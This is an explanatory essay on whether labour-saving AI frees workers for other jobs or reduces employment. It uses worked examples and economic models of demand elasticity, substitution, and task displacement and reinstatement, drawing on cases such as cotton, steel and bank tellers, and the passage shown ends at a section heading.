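# Does labour-saving AI free workers for other jobs or reduce employment? Knowledge work, physical work and the limits of reallocation

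## What it means for a technology to save labour

A technology saves labour when people need fewer hours of work to produce the same thing. The threshing machine did this for grain, and the automatic telephone exchange did it for connecting calls. In the 2020s, AI systems that read and write text have begun to do it for programming, drafting and analysis. Economists argue more about what happens to the workers whose time is saved than about the saving itself. Those workers may produce more in the same trade, move to other work, or stop working.

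Suppose an office has ten analysts, each of whom writes one report in a forty-hour week, and the firm buys an AI tool that lets each write ten. If customers want a hundred reports a week, all ten analysts stay and the office produces ten times as much. If customers still want only ten, one analyst can write them all, and the other nine have to look for other work, which they may not find. The firm could instead keep all ten and have each work four hours a week, though few firms do. Demand could also settle between ten and a hundred reports, or rise above a hundred, so that the firm hires more analysts.

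| Result | Reports a week | Analysts | Hours worked | Reports per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the tool | 10 | 10 | 400 | 0.025 |
| Ten times the reports | 100 | 10 | 400 | 0.25 |
| Three times the reports | 30 | 3 | 120 | 0.25 |
| Same reports, one analyst | 10 | 1 | 40 | 0.25 |
| Same reports, short week for all | 10 | 10 | 40 | 0.25 |
| Demand outgrows the tool | 150 | 15 | 600 | 0.25 |

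The last column is labour productivity. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics, which publishes the official figures, defines it in *Office of Productivity and Technology* as real output (the quantity of goods and services) divided by hours worked. It rises tenfold in every row after the first, so that column alone shows that the tool worked but not whether nine people lost their jobs.

Output per hour can be misleading for a whole economy, because people without a job work no hours and are left out of the calculation. Suppose an hour of an analyst's work was worth $50 before the tool, which makes each report worth $2,000. One analyst now produces $20,000 of reports a week, at the old prices, in forty hours. If the other nine are idle, output per hour across the group is $500. If the nine find full-time jobs in cafés, where each produces $30 an hour, the group's output rises by more than half,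 to $30,800, but its output per hour falls to $77.

*What Can Labor Productivity Tell Us About the U.S. Economy?* (2014), by Shawn Sprague, an economist at the Bureau of Labor Statistics, reports that US business productivity grew by 5.6 per cent between the last quarter of 2008 and the last quarter of 2009, the fastest four-quarter growth in more than 35 years. The country was in its last big recession, and productivity rose because hours worked fell by about 6 per cent while output fell by about half a per cent. Unemployment neared 10 per cent. By contrast, output grew by 42 per cent between 1998 and 2013. People worked the same total of 194 billion hours in both years, although the population had grown by more than 40 million.

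Changes in output and hours matter more than the ratio between them. In the year to the second quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity up 2.2 percent from second quarter 2025 to second quarter 2026* (2026), output outside farming rose by 2.5 per cent and hours by 0.2 per cent, which at least rules out a fall in total hours. The next headline figure, a 2.1 per cent rise in productivity in the year to the third quarter, could by itself have come from almost any combination of changes in output and hours. Even separate figures for the two don't establish the cause, since the agency's *Technical note* warns that productivity figures reflect many influences jointly, and AI is at most one of them.

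Total working hours can also fall without a matching fall in the number of jobs. Alex Tabarrok, an economist at George Mason University, noted in *AI, Unemployment and Work* (2026), on the blog Marginal Revolution, that 40 per cent unemployment and a three-day week for everyone involve roughly the same number of hours. Americans have already taken much of their saved labour as leisure, with annual hours falling from nearly 3,000 in 1870 to about 1,800 without a matching rise in unemployment. But the two outcomes differ enormously in who has an income, and a shorter week for nurses does not help an unemployed analyst who cannot nurse. Employers may also not offer a shorter week. Lichtenberg (2026), in *You’re looking at the AI revolution all wrong, top economist says*, quoted an executive at the business-data company Dun & Bradstreet who had cut an eight-hour job to two hours and now expected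 twenty hours' worth of work instead.

### Where the jobs are counted

Whether AI has destroyed or spared jobs can depend on where they are counted, because employment can fall at one level while it rises at another. Researchers can count jobs in a single firm, in an occupation (everyone who does the same kind of work, whoever employs them), in an industry (every firm that sells the same kind of product, whatever work its staff do) or in the whole economy.

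Suppose the office keeps one analyst and dismisses nine. Nine hospitals that never had enough work to justify an analyst now find that one with the tool is worth a salary, and each hires one of the nine. Employment falls by nine in both the firm and the research industry, since hospitals belong to another industry, but the occupation loses no jobs. If the firm instead replaces the nine analysts with nine salespeople, the occupation shrinks but the firm and the industry do not.

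Employment can fall across an industry even when the firm that adopts a labour-saving tool keeps all its staff. Suppose ten such offices share a market for a hundred reports a week. One buys the tool, cuts its price and takes the entire market with its existing ten analysts. The other nine close, and ninety analysts lose their jobs. A survey of only the firms that use AI would find no job losses.

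American farming is the standard example of an industry losing jobs without total employment falling. Agriculture employed 41 per cent of US workers in 1900 and 2 per cent in 2000, as Scott Wolla noted in the St. Louis Fed's *Examining the “Lump of Labor” Fallacy Using a Simple Economic Model* (2020). The same can happen when an occupation shrinks. Most switchboard operator jobs disappeared between 1920 and 1940, but according to the National Academies' *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Work* (2025), clerical and service jobs in the same cities grew enough to replace them.

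Neither count tracks individual people. The new job may go to someone else, perhaps someone younger, while the person who lost the old one retires early or accepts lower pay. The count can also stay steady while the work itself changes. Secretaries used to take shorthand and file papers, and the National Academies observe that their successors do expense accounts and plan events. That is also reallocation (the movement of workers from one task, occupation or sector to another), even though nobody changed jobs.

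### Two simple views

Public argument about machines and jobs tends to rest on one of two assumptions. The first is that there is a fixed amount of work to do, so every hour a machine takes over is an hour lost to people. Economists call this the lump of labour fallacy. The phrase probably comes from David Schloss. Angry Bear's *LOMPIGHEID* traces it to his 1891 article on why working men disliked piece-work (payment by the item). Schloss thought the men objected because they believed a fast worker took jobs from others.

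The amount of work depends on what people buy, and new technology changes what they can afford. *Will Artificial Intelligence Turn Out to Be a Dream Killer?* (2026), from the technology-policy think tank ITIF, sets out the usual argument that savings from higher productivity come back as higher wages, higher profits or lower prices, and that people spend those savings, which creates jobs elsewhere, such as for personal trainers.

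Suppose an office sets the price of a report to cover only the analyst's wage of $50 an hour, ignoring the cost of the AI tool. If the tool cuts the time for a report from forty hours to four, the price can fall from $2,000 to $200. Customers who still buy ten reports a week then save $18,000 a week. If the firm does not cut its price, its owners keep that $18,000 instead. Either way, someone has more money to spend, and at $50 an hour it would pay for 360 hours of other people's work each week, or nine full-time jobs.

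But the nine dismissed analysts used to earn that $18,000 and can no longer spend it. The number of jobs it supports now depends on what its new owners buy. It supports eighteen jobs if they spend it on personal trainers at $25 an hour, but may support hardly any if they buy beachfront land or more software.

This matters because calling worries about AI a fallacy has become a stock reply. *The "AI Job Apocalypse" Is a Complete Fantasy*, an essay from Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), a venture capital firm that invests in technology companies, dismisses the fear of mass job loss as the old fallacy "with updated branding", because human wants have no fixed limit. Fortune (2026) reported a second argument from the firm's co-founder Ben Horowitz, that AI has been advancing since at least 2012 and the catastrophe has not arrived. This second argument is weak, since for most of those years no AI system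 could have written a usable report. The first is right about wants, but it does not follow that people will satisfy their new wants by paying other people.

Economists have long accused people who propose sharing out working hours of assuming that the quantity of work is fixed. Walker criticises this habit in *The "Lump-of-Labor" Case Against Work-Sharing*. Someone can favour a shorter week in a slump because there is too little work that year, without thinking that the quantity is fixed for ever.

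The opposite assumption is that freed workers always find other work. Wolla gives a careful version in the St. Louis Fed article, writing that in the long run the number of people who want to work more or less determines the number of jobs. This happens because wages fall, or productivity rises, until employers want to hire everyone. The claim is weaker than it sounds, because it would hold even if all nine analysts could find jobs only at half their old pay. It would also hold if some of them refused such jobs and gave up looking, since they would no longer count among those who want to work. Wolla accepts that specialised workers can drop out of the labour force in this way.

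The historical record favours the optimists, since rich countries have mechanised one trade after another and most people still have jobs. But nobody has shown that this outcome was inevitable. The National Academies note that machines take over old tasks at the same time as new tasks appear for people, and that "there is no reason to assume that these forces exactly offset one another."

In *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930), John Maynard Keynes defined technological unemployment as unemployment that arises when people discover ways to economise on labour faster than they find new uses for it. He thought it "only a temporary phase of maladjustment", and expected later generations to share out the remaining work, perhaps in a fifteen-hour week. His definition is still the most useful one because it leaves open how quickly new uses will be found, whereas people who believe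 in a lump of labour assume there will be none and people who believe that work always turns up assume they will always come fast enough.

### Knowledge work and physical work

The ten analysts do knowledge work, which people can do entirely by handling information, and so could do remotely. Physical work needs a body or a machine on site. Manual labour is the part of physical work that people do mainly by hand. The division between knowledge work and physical work follows *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work* (2025), in which Kording, an AI researcher, and Marinescu, an economist, use it to build a model of wages.

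Whether a job is knowledge work or physical work is a separate question from how much skill it takes. Surgeons train for many years but still have to be at the operating table, and Kording and Marinescu class surgery as physical work. They do the same with live courtroom argument and classroom teaching, although the older, more familiar division into cognitive and manual tasks would class all three as cognitive. Electricians and cabinetmakers are also skilled physical workers. A clerk who copies addresses from forms into a database only handles information, yet needs little training.

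Skill mainly affects pay, because it limits how many people can do a job. The National Academies point out that air traffic controllers and school crossing guards both make quick decisions to prevent fatal collisions. But in 2021 the median controller in the US earned $131,000 and the median crossing guard $31,500, because few people have a controller's training. Whether a job is knowledge work or physical work affects what kind of machine could take it over. Software alone may be enough to replace the clerk and the analysts, but replacing the surgeon or the electrician also requires a robot.

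Most jobs combine knowledge work and physical work. A teacher prepares lessons, which is knowledge work, and manages a room full of children, which is physical work. The line between the two is also less sharp than the definition suggests. Kording and Marinescu take the 60 per cent of workers who could telework at the height of the COVID-19 pandemic as a sign that knowledge tasks make up a large share of all work. But schools also taught remotely then, and pupils in districts with virtual lessons did significantly worse, so some of the work done from home was physical work done badly.

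### Two elasticities

How many analysts keep their jobs depends largely on how much more customers buy when the price falls. Economists measure this with the price elasticity of demand, the percentage by which the quantity bought rises when the price falls by one per cent. At an elasticity of 2, a price cut of one per cent sells two per cent more reports. Demand is elastic when the number is above one and inelastic when it is below. People do not eat much more salt when it gets cheaper, but cheaper air fares have filled many extra planes.

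*How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, on the newsletter aleximas, gives an example similar to the office, in which ten workers who each made one calculator a day learn to make ten. If people want roughly as many calculators as before, the firm dismisses nine workers, but if demand is elastic enough, it hires more. The economist James Bessen used the same idea to model the rise and fall of whole industries. Elasticity can change as a product gets cheaper, since people who were short of something at the old price may have plenty of it at the new one.

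The elasticity of substitution measures how readily one input or product replaces another when their relative price changes. If the price of butter rises by one per cent relative to margarine, and shoppers increase the ratio of margarine to butter they buy by three per cent, the elasticity is 3. It is much lower between an architect's drawings and a bricklayer's work. When drawings become cheap, a builder may order a few more versions of the plan, but extra drawings cannot replace bricklaying. Economists call two things complements when this elasticity is below one. When it is zero, the two are used in fixed proportions, as a bicycle needs one frame and two wheels however cheap wheels become.

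## When cheaper output creates more jobs in the same industry

The office with ten analysts could end up with one analyst or fifteen, depending on how many more reports customers buy when the price falls. In *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs*, Bessen (2019) derived a general rule for a whole industry, using cloth as the example.

If each worker makes A yards of cloth a week, L workers make A × L yards. Bessen assumes that competition drives the price of a yard, p, down to the wages paid to make it, so p = w/A, where w is the weekly wage. Factories make as much cloth as customers want at that price, D(p). Therefore A × L = D(p), and L = D(p)/A.

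In this formula, higher productivity (A) reduces the labour needed for each yard of cloth, but it also lowers the price, so people buy more. When A rises by one per cent, each yard needs one per cent less labour, the price falls by about one per cent, and sales rise by ε per cent, where ε is the price elasticity of demand. Employment therefore changes by (ε − 1) per cent. With an elasticity of 1.5, employment rises by half a per cent, and with an elasticity of 0.5, it falls by half a per cent.

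These percentages compound over a large change. If the wage and the elasticity ε stay the same, a tenfold rise in productivity multiplies output by 10 to the power ε and employment by 10 to the power (ε − 1).

| Price elasticity | Output after a tenfold gain | Jobs after a tenfold gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Unchanged | Down 90 per cent |
| 0.5 | 3.2 times | Down 68 per cent |
| 1 | 10 times | Unchanged |
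| 2 | 100 times | 10 times |

In this model, all the money customers spend on cloth goes to weavers, so at a fixed wage the number of weavers rises only if customers spend more on cloth in total after its price falls. At an elasticity of 0.5, customers buy three times as much cloth, but two-thirds of the weavers still lose their jobs.

The last row also depends on the industry being small, as Bessen assumes. An industry that already employs a tenth of all workers cannot employ ten times as many, and its wages would start to rise long before it reached that limit.

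### Why demand runs out

The elasticity rarely stays the same as a product gets cheaper, although the table assumes it does. The French engineer Jules Dupuit explained why in 1844. When stone is expensive, people buy it only for the uses they value most. As it gets cheaper, they also use it in place of brick and wood, and then to pave roads. Bessen builds his demand curve on the same idea, with each customer buying enough of a product for every use worth more to them than the price.

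Suppose the ten analysts' customers consider buying 110 different reports each week. The most valuable report is worth $2,200 to them, and each one after that is worth $20 less. At the old price of $2,000, they buy the ten that are worth more than that.

| Productivity | Price of a report | Reports a week | Analysts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the tool | $2,000 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 times | $1,000 | 60 | 30 |
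| 5 times | $400 | 90 | 18 |
| 10 times | $200 | 100 | 10 |
| 20 times | $100 | 105 | 5 |
| 100 times | $20 | 109 | 1 |

Employment triples and then falls, although productivity rises throughout the table. At first, many reports are worth slightly less than the price, so a price cut brings in a lot of new business. Later, nearly every report that anyone wants is already being written, so further cuts add few sales. Employment peaks at the price where the elasticity falls below one. Bessen proves that for several common distributions of values, including the bell curve, the elasticity is above one when the price is high enough and below one when it is low enough.

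An elasticity measured at today's price is therefore a poor guide to the effect of a tenfold productivity gain. At $2,000, a one per cent price cut raises sales by one report, or ten per cent, so the elasticity is 10. If it stayed at 10 as the price fell, a tenfold gain would multiply the number of analysts by a billion, whereas in the table the number stays at ten.

Bessen argues that when demand is elastic, faster technical change creates jobs faster. This holds while employment is still rising, but faster change also brings the peak sooner, and a single large advance can skip the period of job growth entirely. An office that went straight from no tool to a twentyfold gain in productivity would lose half its analysts without first adding any. Bessen expected that AI that cut costs rapidly could cause this kind of reversal in finance and health care.

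### Cotton, steel and cars

Bessen (2017), in *Automation and Jobs*, tested the idea on up to two centuries of US data for cotton textiles, steel and cars. He fitted a demand curve to US consumption per person as productivity rose, assuming that a few uses are worth far more than the rest. By his estimates, which he calls very rough, the elasticity of demand fell steeply between the start and end of each series.

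| Industry | First year | Elasticity | Last year | Elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotton | 1810 | 2.13 | 1995 | 0.02 |
| Steel | 1860 | 3.49 | 1982 | 0.16 |
| Cars | 1910 | 6.77 | 2007 | 0.15 |

The curves account for at least 98 per cent of the variation in consumption (an R-squared of 0.982 or higher), but many smooth curves would fit closely because consumption and productivity both rose for generations. Employment is a harder test. Bessen calculated it from the fitted demand, population, imports, productivity and working hours. The results follow the long rise and fall of jobs in all three industries, but miss the collapse in jobs during the Great Depression and the extra car workers employed during the Second World War.

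Cotton is the clearest example of the rising half. Over the nineteenth century, labour productivity in US cotton textiles rose almost thirtyfold and consumption of cotton cloth rose a hundredfold. Those two changes alone would require more than three times as much labour. *Toil and Technology* (Bessen, 2015) also reports that power looms removed 98 per cent of the labour needed to weave a yard of cloth, yet factories employed more weavers, which required their output to grow more than fiftyfold.

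Some of these new jobs replaced household work that had not been counted as jobs. Bessen points out that early in the nineteenth century, American farm households made much of the country's cloth, slowly and for their own use. The average adult had one set of clothes. By the middle of the twentieth century, most people had full closets and used cloth for curtains and upholstery, so they bought little more when prices fell further.

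Employment later fell in both textiles and steel. US mills that wove cotton and man-made fibres employed over 300,000 production workers in 1958 and 16,000 in 2011. In primary steel, the number fell from over 500,000 to 100,000. Imports caused part of the loss, and actual employment fell below Bessen's estimates in textiles after 1995 and in steel after 1982.

Productivity in textiles and steel grew at similar rates when employment was rising and when it was falling, so faster improvement in machines does not explain the later decline. Rising incomes must account for some of the 100-fold increase, since richer people buy more cloth at any price. But between 1810 and 2011 US income per person rose 30-fold while output per hour in cotton rose more than 800-fold, and Bessen concludes that prices often mattered far more than incomes.

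### Cash machines and bank tellers

Cash machines are the best-known example of this in a service industry. US banks began installing them in the 1970s, and their number quadrupled to about 400,000 between 1995 and 2010. The machines took over tellers' most common tasks, yet the number of tellers rose from 500,000 in 1980 to about 550,000 in 2010, according to a research brief from MIT's Initiative on the Digital Economy (2016).

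Bessen gives two reasons. The average urban branch needed 20 tellers in 1988 but only 13 in 2004. This made branches cheaper to run, and banks competing for customers opened 43 per cent more urban branches. Tellers also spent less time handling cash and more time selling financial services to customers they knew, which made each teller more valuable to the bank.

The first reason does not fully explain the result. If the two figures cover the same years, urban branches employed 93 per cent as many tellers at the end as at the start (13/20 × 1.43), so new branches made up for most but not all of the labour saved. Banks also had other reasons to expand. Narayanan, Ratnadiwakara and Strahan, in *How Technology Hits Our Local Bank Branches*, link the long growth in branches to deregulation, which set off a wave of mergers in the 1980s and 1990s.

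The growth ended around 2010, when the US had more than 90,000 branches. By 2023 it had lost roughly 20,000 of them, as customers moved to online and mobile banking. The Burning Glass Institute's *The Case of the Vanishing Teller* reports that teller employment has fallen by nearly 30 per cent since 2010 and job postings by almost two-thirds. *Tellers*, an entry in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' handbook of occupations, lists 339,200 teller jobs in 2025 and projects 13 per cent fewer by 2035.

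In Bessen's formula, the cash machine raised A, the number of customers each teller could serve. The banking app lowered D, the demand for branch services, because people who can deposit a cheque by phone have little reason to visit a branch at any price. Tellers kept their jobs for more than thirty years after cash machines took over much of their work, but many lost them when customers switched to banking apps. A law firm that uses AI to draft contracts more cheaply could also lose jobs if its clients start drafting their own.

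### Costs, profits, trade and full automation

A tenfold rise in productivity rarely cuts a price by 90 per cent. Wages are only part of most prices, a firm with few rivals may keep some of the saving as profit, and the supplier of an AI tool will charge for it. Suppose the office's customers receive only half the saving, so the price of a report falls from $2,000 to $1,100 instead of to $200. At a constant elasticity of 2, they buy 33 reports a week instead of ten. With the tool, 3.3 analysts can write those, so two-thirds of the jobs disappear. If customers had received the whole saving, the number of jobs would have risen tenfold at the same elasticity.

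If a one per cent rise in productivity lowers the price by only s per cent, employment changes by (s × ε − 1) per cent. When s is a half, the elasticity ε has to exceed 2 before the industry adds jobs. If firms with market power add the same percentage margin to their costs as before, the price still falls in proportion to the wage bill, so their market power does not raise this threshold.

Trade affects where the jobs appear. Cheaper cloth can raise demand everywhere while the weaving moves abroad, as happened to American mills. A country that exports the product can gain more jobs than its own customers would support. Such a country can face very elastic demand even when customers as a group want no more than before, as did the office that took the whole market from nine rivals. An elasticity measured at one firm or in one exporting country can therefore greatly overstate the elasticity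 for the industry.

The extra sales may also come later than the labour savings, and Bessen's formula does not account for this delay. In *AI and the Two Margins of Work*, Esposito and Zhang (2026) simulated a whole economy in which firms need time to expand. A sudden gain in AI efficiency immediately cut paid hours by 4.6 per cent. When the same gain was spread over seven years, hours fell by only a quarter of a per cent and recovered after about seven years. In their model, total hours would not fall if firms could expand instantly.

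Finally, the formula holds only if every unit of output still needs some human labour. If AI writes the reports without an analyst, selling more of them creates no jobs for analysts. Bessen accepts this but argues that full automation of an occupation has been rare. Of the 271 occupations in the 1950 US census, he found only one, elevator operator, that had disappeared by 2010 largely because of automation. Others, such as boarding-house keeper and telegraph operator, disappeared because people stopped wanting the service. When he first presented the chapter in 2017, he expected AI to automate most jobs only in part over the next ten or twenty years, because the AI of the time failed badly at many human tasks. Language models have since learned many of those tasks, so his census count is weaker evidence about them than about earlier machines.

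### Demand for software, translation, law and design

Whether cheaper output creates more jobs for programmers, translators, lawyers and designers depends on the price elasticity of demand for their work. There appear to be no published estimates from 2025 or 2026 for any of these four occupations.

The nearest figure is for demand for AI itself. Anthropic (2025), which makes the Claude models, compared the tasks for which customers used Claude through its programming interface. Customers used it more for expensive tasks than for cheap ones, presumably because the expensive tasks were worth more to them. Among otherwise similar tasks, though, a cost one per cent higher went with 0.29 per cent less use. At that elasticity, a tenfold fall in cost would only about double the use of AI. Anthropic calls the analysis preliminary, and it measures demand for AI as an input, not how much more software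 people would buy if software cost less.

Many people expect demand for software to be elastic. *When Digitalization Transforms Itself* (2026) makes the typical argument that cheaper programming makes it worthwhile to write software for one person or a temporary need. The paper cites the Jevons paradox, named after the nineteenth-century economist who noticed that more efficient steam engines increased the total use of coal. It treats the paradox only as a rule of thumb and gives no figure for the elasticity.

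The argument is plausible about the amount of software but weaker about the number of programming jobs. If programmers became ten times as productive, their employment would grow only if demand for software grew more than tenfold. The new uses would also be ones that were not worth paying for before. If a program is worth $50 to its only user, that user would pay for at most one hour of a programmer's time at $50 an hour, and may well ask an AI to write it instead.

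Evidence on legal work is older and only suggestive. Bessen notes that paralegal employment grew while law firms were adopting software that searches documents for lawsuits. An earlier version of Bessen's paper found that computer use was associated with falling employment in manufacturing but not in other sectors. This would make sense if demand for services was further from being satisfied than demand for goods. Neither result isolates the effect of a lower price.

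Recent job numbers are worse in design and the arts. Politano (2026), in *AI and the Fall? of the Creative Class*, reports that US creative industries have lost more than 200,000 jobs in four years, though he considers AI's share of the loss extremely difficult to prove. Even if AI caused all of it, we couldn't calculate the elasticity of demand without knowing how far prices fell and how much more work customers bought.

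Lower prices will still probably increase demand more for some services than for others. A company needs only one set of annual accounts however cheap accountants become, but most of what people write is never translated, so demand for translation has far more room to grow. Whether human translators would do much of the extra work depends on how easily AI can replace them, which Bessen's elasticity does not measure.

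### Adding substitution and movement between jobs

Carpena and Galle (2026), in *The Labor Market Impact of Occupation-Specific Technical Change*, include that second question in the calculation. In their model, each occupation combines workers with machines, and AI makes the machines more productive. The effect on workers depends on three elasticities. The input substitution elasticity, σ, measures how readily employers switch between workers and machines when their relative cost changes. The final demand elasticity, ψ, is Bessen's ε applied to the occupation's output. The third, κ, measures how readily workers move between occupations when relative pay changes.

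Better AI leads firms to use fewer workers per unit of output, but it also lowers the price, so customers want more. Demand for an occupation's workers rises relative to other occupations if ψ, the price elasticity of demand for their output, is larger than σ, the elasticity of substitution between workers and AI, and falls if it is smaller. Bessen's test requires only a demand elasticity above one, so this test is stricter whenever σ is above one. Carpena and Galle set ψ at 1.34, an estimate from earlier research. That elasticity would create jobs in Bessen's model, but here it reduces relative demand for the exposed workers if σ is 1.95, the average value Carpena and Galle use.

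In the simplest version of the model, the change in one occupation's wage relative to another's is

change in log relative wage = (σ − ψ)/(κ + σ − 1) × change in log relative cost.

Suppose AI lowers the cost of analysts' output by 10 per cent relative to electricians' output. With σ at 1.95, ψ at 1.34 and κ at 2.9, the fraction is about 0.16, and analysts' wages fall by 1.7 per cent relative to electricians'. The number of analysts falls by 4.7 per cent relative to the number of electricians, because in this model relative employment changes about κ times as much as relative pay. If σ were 0.9 instead, analysts' relative wages would rise by 1.7 per cent. A larger κ makes the wage difference smaller, because analysts who leave raise the pay of those who stay and hold down the pay of the workers they join.

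Carpena and Galle sorted US occupations into routine and non-routine groups and estimated how readily workers move within and between them. Their measure, κ, is higher when workers move more readily. For moves within a group, κ is 4.7 for young workers and 2.9 for older ones. For moves between groups, it is 5.4 for young workers and 1.4 for older ones, so older workers are much less likely to switch between routine and non-routine work. The estimates for young workers are imprecise.

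The least well-supported number is σ, which measures how readily language models replace people in each occupation. Carpena and Galle know of no direct estimate of it, so they assume a range from 0.9 to 3, based mainly on studies of computers and robots. They place each occupation within that range according to whether people who use Claude for that kind of work mostly hand the task over or work through it with the model.

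The simulation bases its productivity gains on an experiment in which consultants with access to GPT-4 finished tasks 25.1 per cent faster. It scales this figure for nine broad occupational groups by AI exposure (how much of each group's work a language model could do). In the simulation, real wages rise in every group because higher productivity makes the things workers buy cheaper. The rise ranges from 3.5 per cent for scientific technicians to 4.8 per cent for mechanics and transport workers. The technicians' share of employment falls by 2.5 per cent, and the share in mechanics and transport grows by almost 1.5 per cent.

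This version of the model has no unemployment, so everyone who leaves an exposed occupation finds another job. In a second version, which includes job search, the employment rate still rises by 2.6 per cent. The results of both versions depend on a gain of about a quarter, far smaller than the tenfold gain in the office, and on the assumed values of σ. In a simpler simulation with three occupations, machines in one occupation become 10 per cent more productive, and the real wages of its workers fall once σ reaches 2.

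## When machines take over tasks and when new tasks appear

Carpena and Galle use a single number, σ, for how readily AI replaces the people in an occupation. Other economists divide each job into tasks and ask which of them a machine takes over. *Automation and New Tasks* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2019) sets out the standard model of this kind. In its example, making a shirt involves designing it, spinning yarn, weaving, dyeing, keeping the accounts and selling it. The firm uses a machine for a task if a machine can do it and costs less than a worker, and people do the other tasks.

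The model measures demand for labour by total pay:

total pay = value of output × labour share

The labour share is the fraction of the value of output that goes to workers. A fall in total pay can come from fewer jobs, lower wages or both, and the model does not determine how much comes from each.

### Displacement, productivity and reinstatement

Suppose an economy consists of 100 tasks, and buyers always spend the same amount on each. People do 60 of the tasks and machines do 40, so the labour share is 60 per cent. If a new machine takes over one of the 60, the labour share falls to 59 per cent, which is called the displacement effect. If output stayed the same, total pay would fall by 1.7 per cent.

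But output rises, because firms adopt the machine only if it lowers their costs. People can then afford more of everything, which raises demand for labour in the 59 tasks that workers still do. This is called the productivity effect. Automation lowers demand for labour when this effect is smaller than the displacement effect.

The reinstatement effect comes from new tasks that people do better than machines. If one of these replaced a task that machines used to do, the labour share in the example would rise to 61 per cent. NBER's *New Insights on Past and Present Impacts of Automation* (2019) cites the internet, which probably reduced the need for corporate librarians but created work for web page designers. In the model, such tasks always raise demand for labour because they increase both output and labour's share of it.

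### Machines that are only slightly cheaper

The displacement effect is the same no matter how good the machine is, but the productivity effect depends on how much money the machine saves. The table applies Acemoglu and Restrepo's formulas to one newly automated task in the 100-task economy, keeping the number of workers and the stock of machines fixed.

| Machine's cost, as a share of the worker's | Tasks people lose | Output | Total pay |
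|---|---|---|---|
| 90 per cent | 1 | Up 0.1 per cent | Down 1.6 per cent |
| 50 per cent | 1 | Up 0.7 per cent | Down 1.0 per cent |
| 20 per cent | 1 | Up 1.6 per cent | Down 0.1 per cent |
| 10 per cent | 1 | Up 2.3 per cent | Up 0.6 per cent |

A machine that costs 90 per cent as much as a worker displaces as many people as one that costs 10 per cent as much, but it adds almost nothing to output, so it creates hardly any demand for other work. Acemoglu and Restrepo call machines that save so little "so-so technologies". One of their examples is automated customer service, which replaced human agents even though most people consider it poor.

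In this example, automating one more task raises total pay only if

ln(worker's cost ÷ machine's cost) > 1 ÷ labour share

where ln is the natural logarithm. At a labour share of 60 per cent, the machine has to be about 5.3 times cheaper than the worker. At 30 per cent, it has to be about 28 times cheaper, because each lost task is then a larger part of the work people have left. The threshold would be lower if firms responded to good machines by building more of them, which the formula does not allow.

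The same machine can be so-so in one country and not in another. If it does an hour's work for $15, it halves the cost where workers earn $30 but saves very little where they earn $16. Acemoglu and Restrepo suggest this may be why automation seems to have been better for workers in Germany, Japan and South Korea, where ageing has made production workers scarce, than in the United States.

A machine can also stop being so-so as it improves, because improvements made after it has taken over a task raise output without displacing anyone else. An AI system that answers customers' questions at 90 per cent of an agent's cost lowers demand for labour when it arrives, but that demand recovers if the system's cost later falls to 10 per cent. The former agents may still be worse off, because the new demand is for the other 59 tasks, which they may not be able to do.

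### The United States since 1947

Acemoglu and Restrepo used the model to study why total pay in the US grew more slowly after 1987. They divided the total pay of private-sector employees by the population and split the growth of that figure into several parts. Their data came from official statistics on output, pay and capital for 43 industries from 1947 to 1987 and 61 industries from 1987 to 2017.

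They measured the productivity effect as the growth of output per person. They then estimated how much of the change in pay came from output moving between industries with different labour shares, and how much from firms' ordinary response to changes in the cost of labour and capital. For that response they assumed an elasticity of substitution of 0.8, based on earlier research. They attributed any remaining change in an industry's labour share to changes in who or what does its tasks. They averaged this remainder over five years and counted it as displacement if it was negative and reinstatement if it was positive.

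| Per cent a year | 1947–1987 | 1987–2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in total pay per person | 2.5 | 1.33 |
| Productivity effect | 2.4 | 1.54 |
| Displacement effect | −0.48 | −0.70 |
| Reinstatement effect | +0.47 | +0.35 |

In the first period, new tasks almost exactly offset the tasks that machines took over. After 1987, machines displaced workers faster and new tasks appeared more slowly, and the gap reduced demand for labour by about 10 per cent over the thirty years. In manufacturing, displacement alone reduced it by about 30 per cent. Slower productivity growth still explains more of the slowdown in pay. It lowered annual pay growth by 0.86 percentage points, compared with 0.34 for the change in tasks.

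The method estimates automation and new tasks from changes in the labour share that other causes do not explain, without direct data on machines or tasks. If firms gained more power over their customers or employees and kept more of their income as profit, the labour share would also fall, and the method could count this as automation. It also counts work that firms move abroad as automation. When an industry automates some tasks while adding others, the method measures only the net effect, so both effects may be larger than the estimates.

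As a check, Acemoglu and Restrepo compared their results with separate measures of automation and new tasks. Industries with more robots or more routine jobs had larger shifts against labour, and industries with more new job titles had shifts in its favour. But each measure alone explains only 8 to 18 per cent of the differences between industries, so much of the variation could have other causes.

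### Work that did not exist in 1940

Job titles give more direct evidence of new tasks. The US Census Bureau keeps an index of the titles people write on its forms, and adds a title once enough people report it. "Conference planner" entered the index in 1990, "artificial intelligence specialist" in 2000 and "cybersecurity analyst" in 2018. *New Frontiers* (Autor, Chin and colleagues, 2024) uses eight decades of new titles to show that most Americans now work in specialties that appeared after 1940. A summary of the research in Microeconomic Insights, *The race between automation and new work*, puts the share at about three-fifths of employment in 2018.

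That figure may be too high. Public census files give only each worker's broad occupation, so researchers had to estimate how many people held the new titles. If 10 of the 200 titles in an occupation were new, they assumed that 5 per cent of its workers did new work. *What Makes New Work Different from More Work?* (Autor, Chin and colleagues, 2026) instead uses what individual workers wrote on their forms. It finds that 18.3 per cent of workers between 2011 and 2023 had titles added to the index since 1970, whereas the older method gives about a third. The new estimate is conservative by design, because doubtful matches are counted as old work.

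Only about a third of these workers had titles connected with new technology, such as database administrator. The rest had titles such as drama therapist, which arose more from changes in tastes, incomes and the population. New work can therefore appear in fields that have little to do with the machines that displaced people. But it goes disproportionately to younger and better-educated workers, so more of it may not help a 60-year-old clerk.

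In the 2024 study, Autor and colleagues also compared the text of patents with descriptions of what workers do and what their occupations produce, to find out which inventions lead to new work. Inventions that resembled an occupation's products, and so might improve or extend them, led to new job titles and raised demand for workers in that occupation. Inventions that resembled the workers' own tasks lowered demand and led to no new titles. The losses from this second kind of invention grew after 1980, but the gains from the first kind did not. This is a different kind of evidence from Acemoglu and Restrepo's, and it fits their finding that automation has outpaced the creation of new tasks.

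### When a machine takes over part of a job

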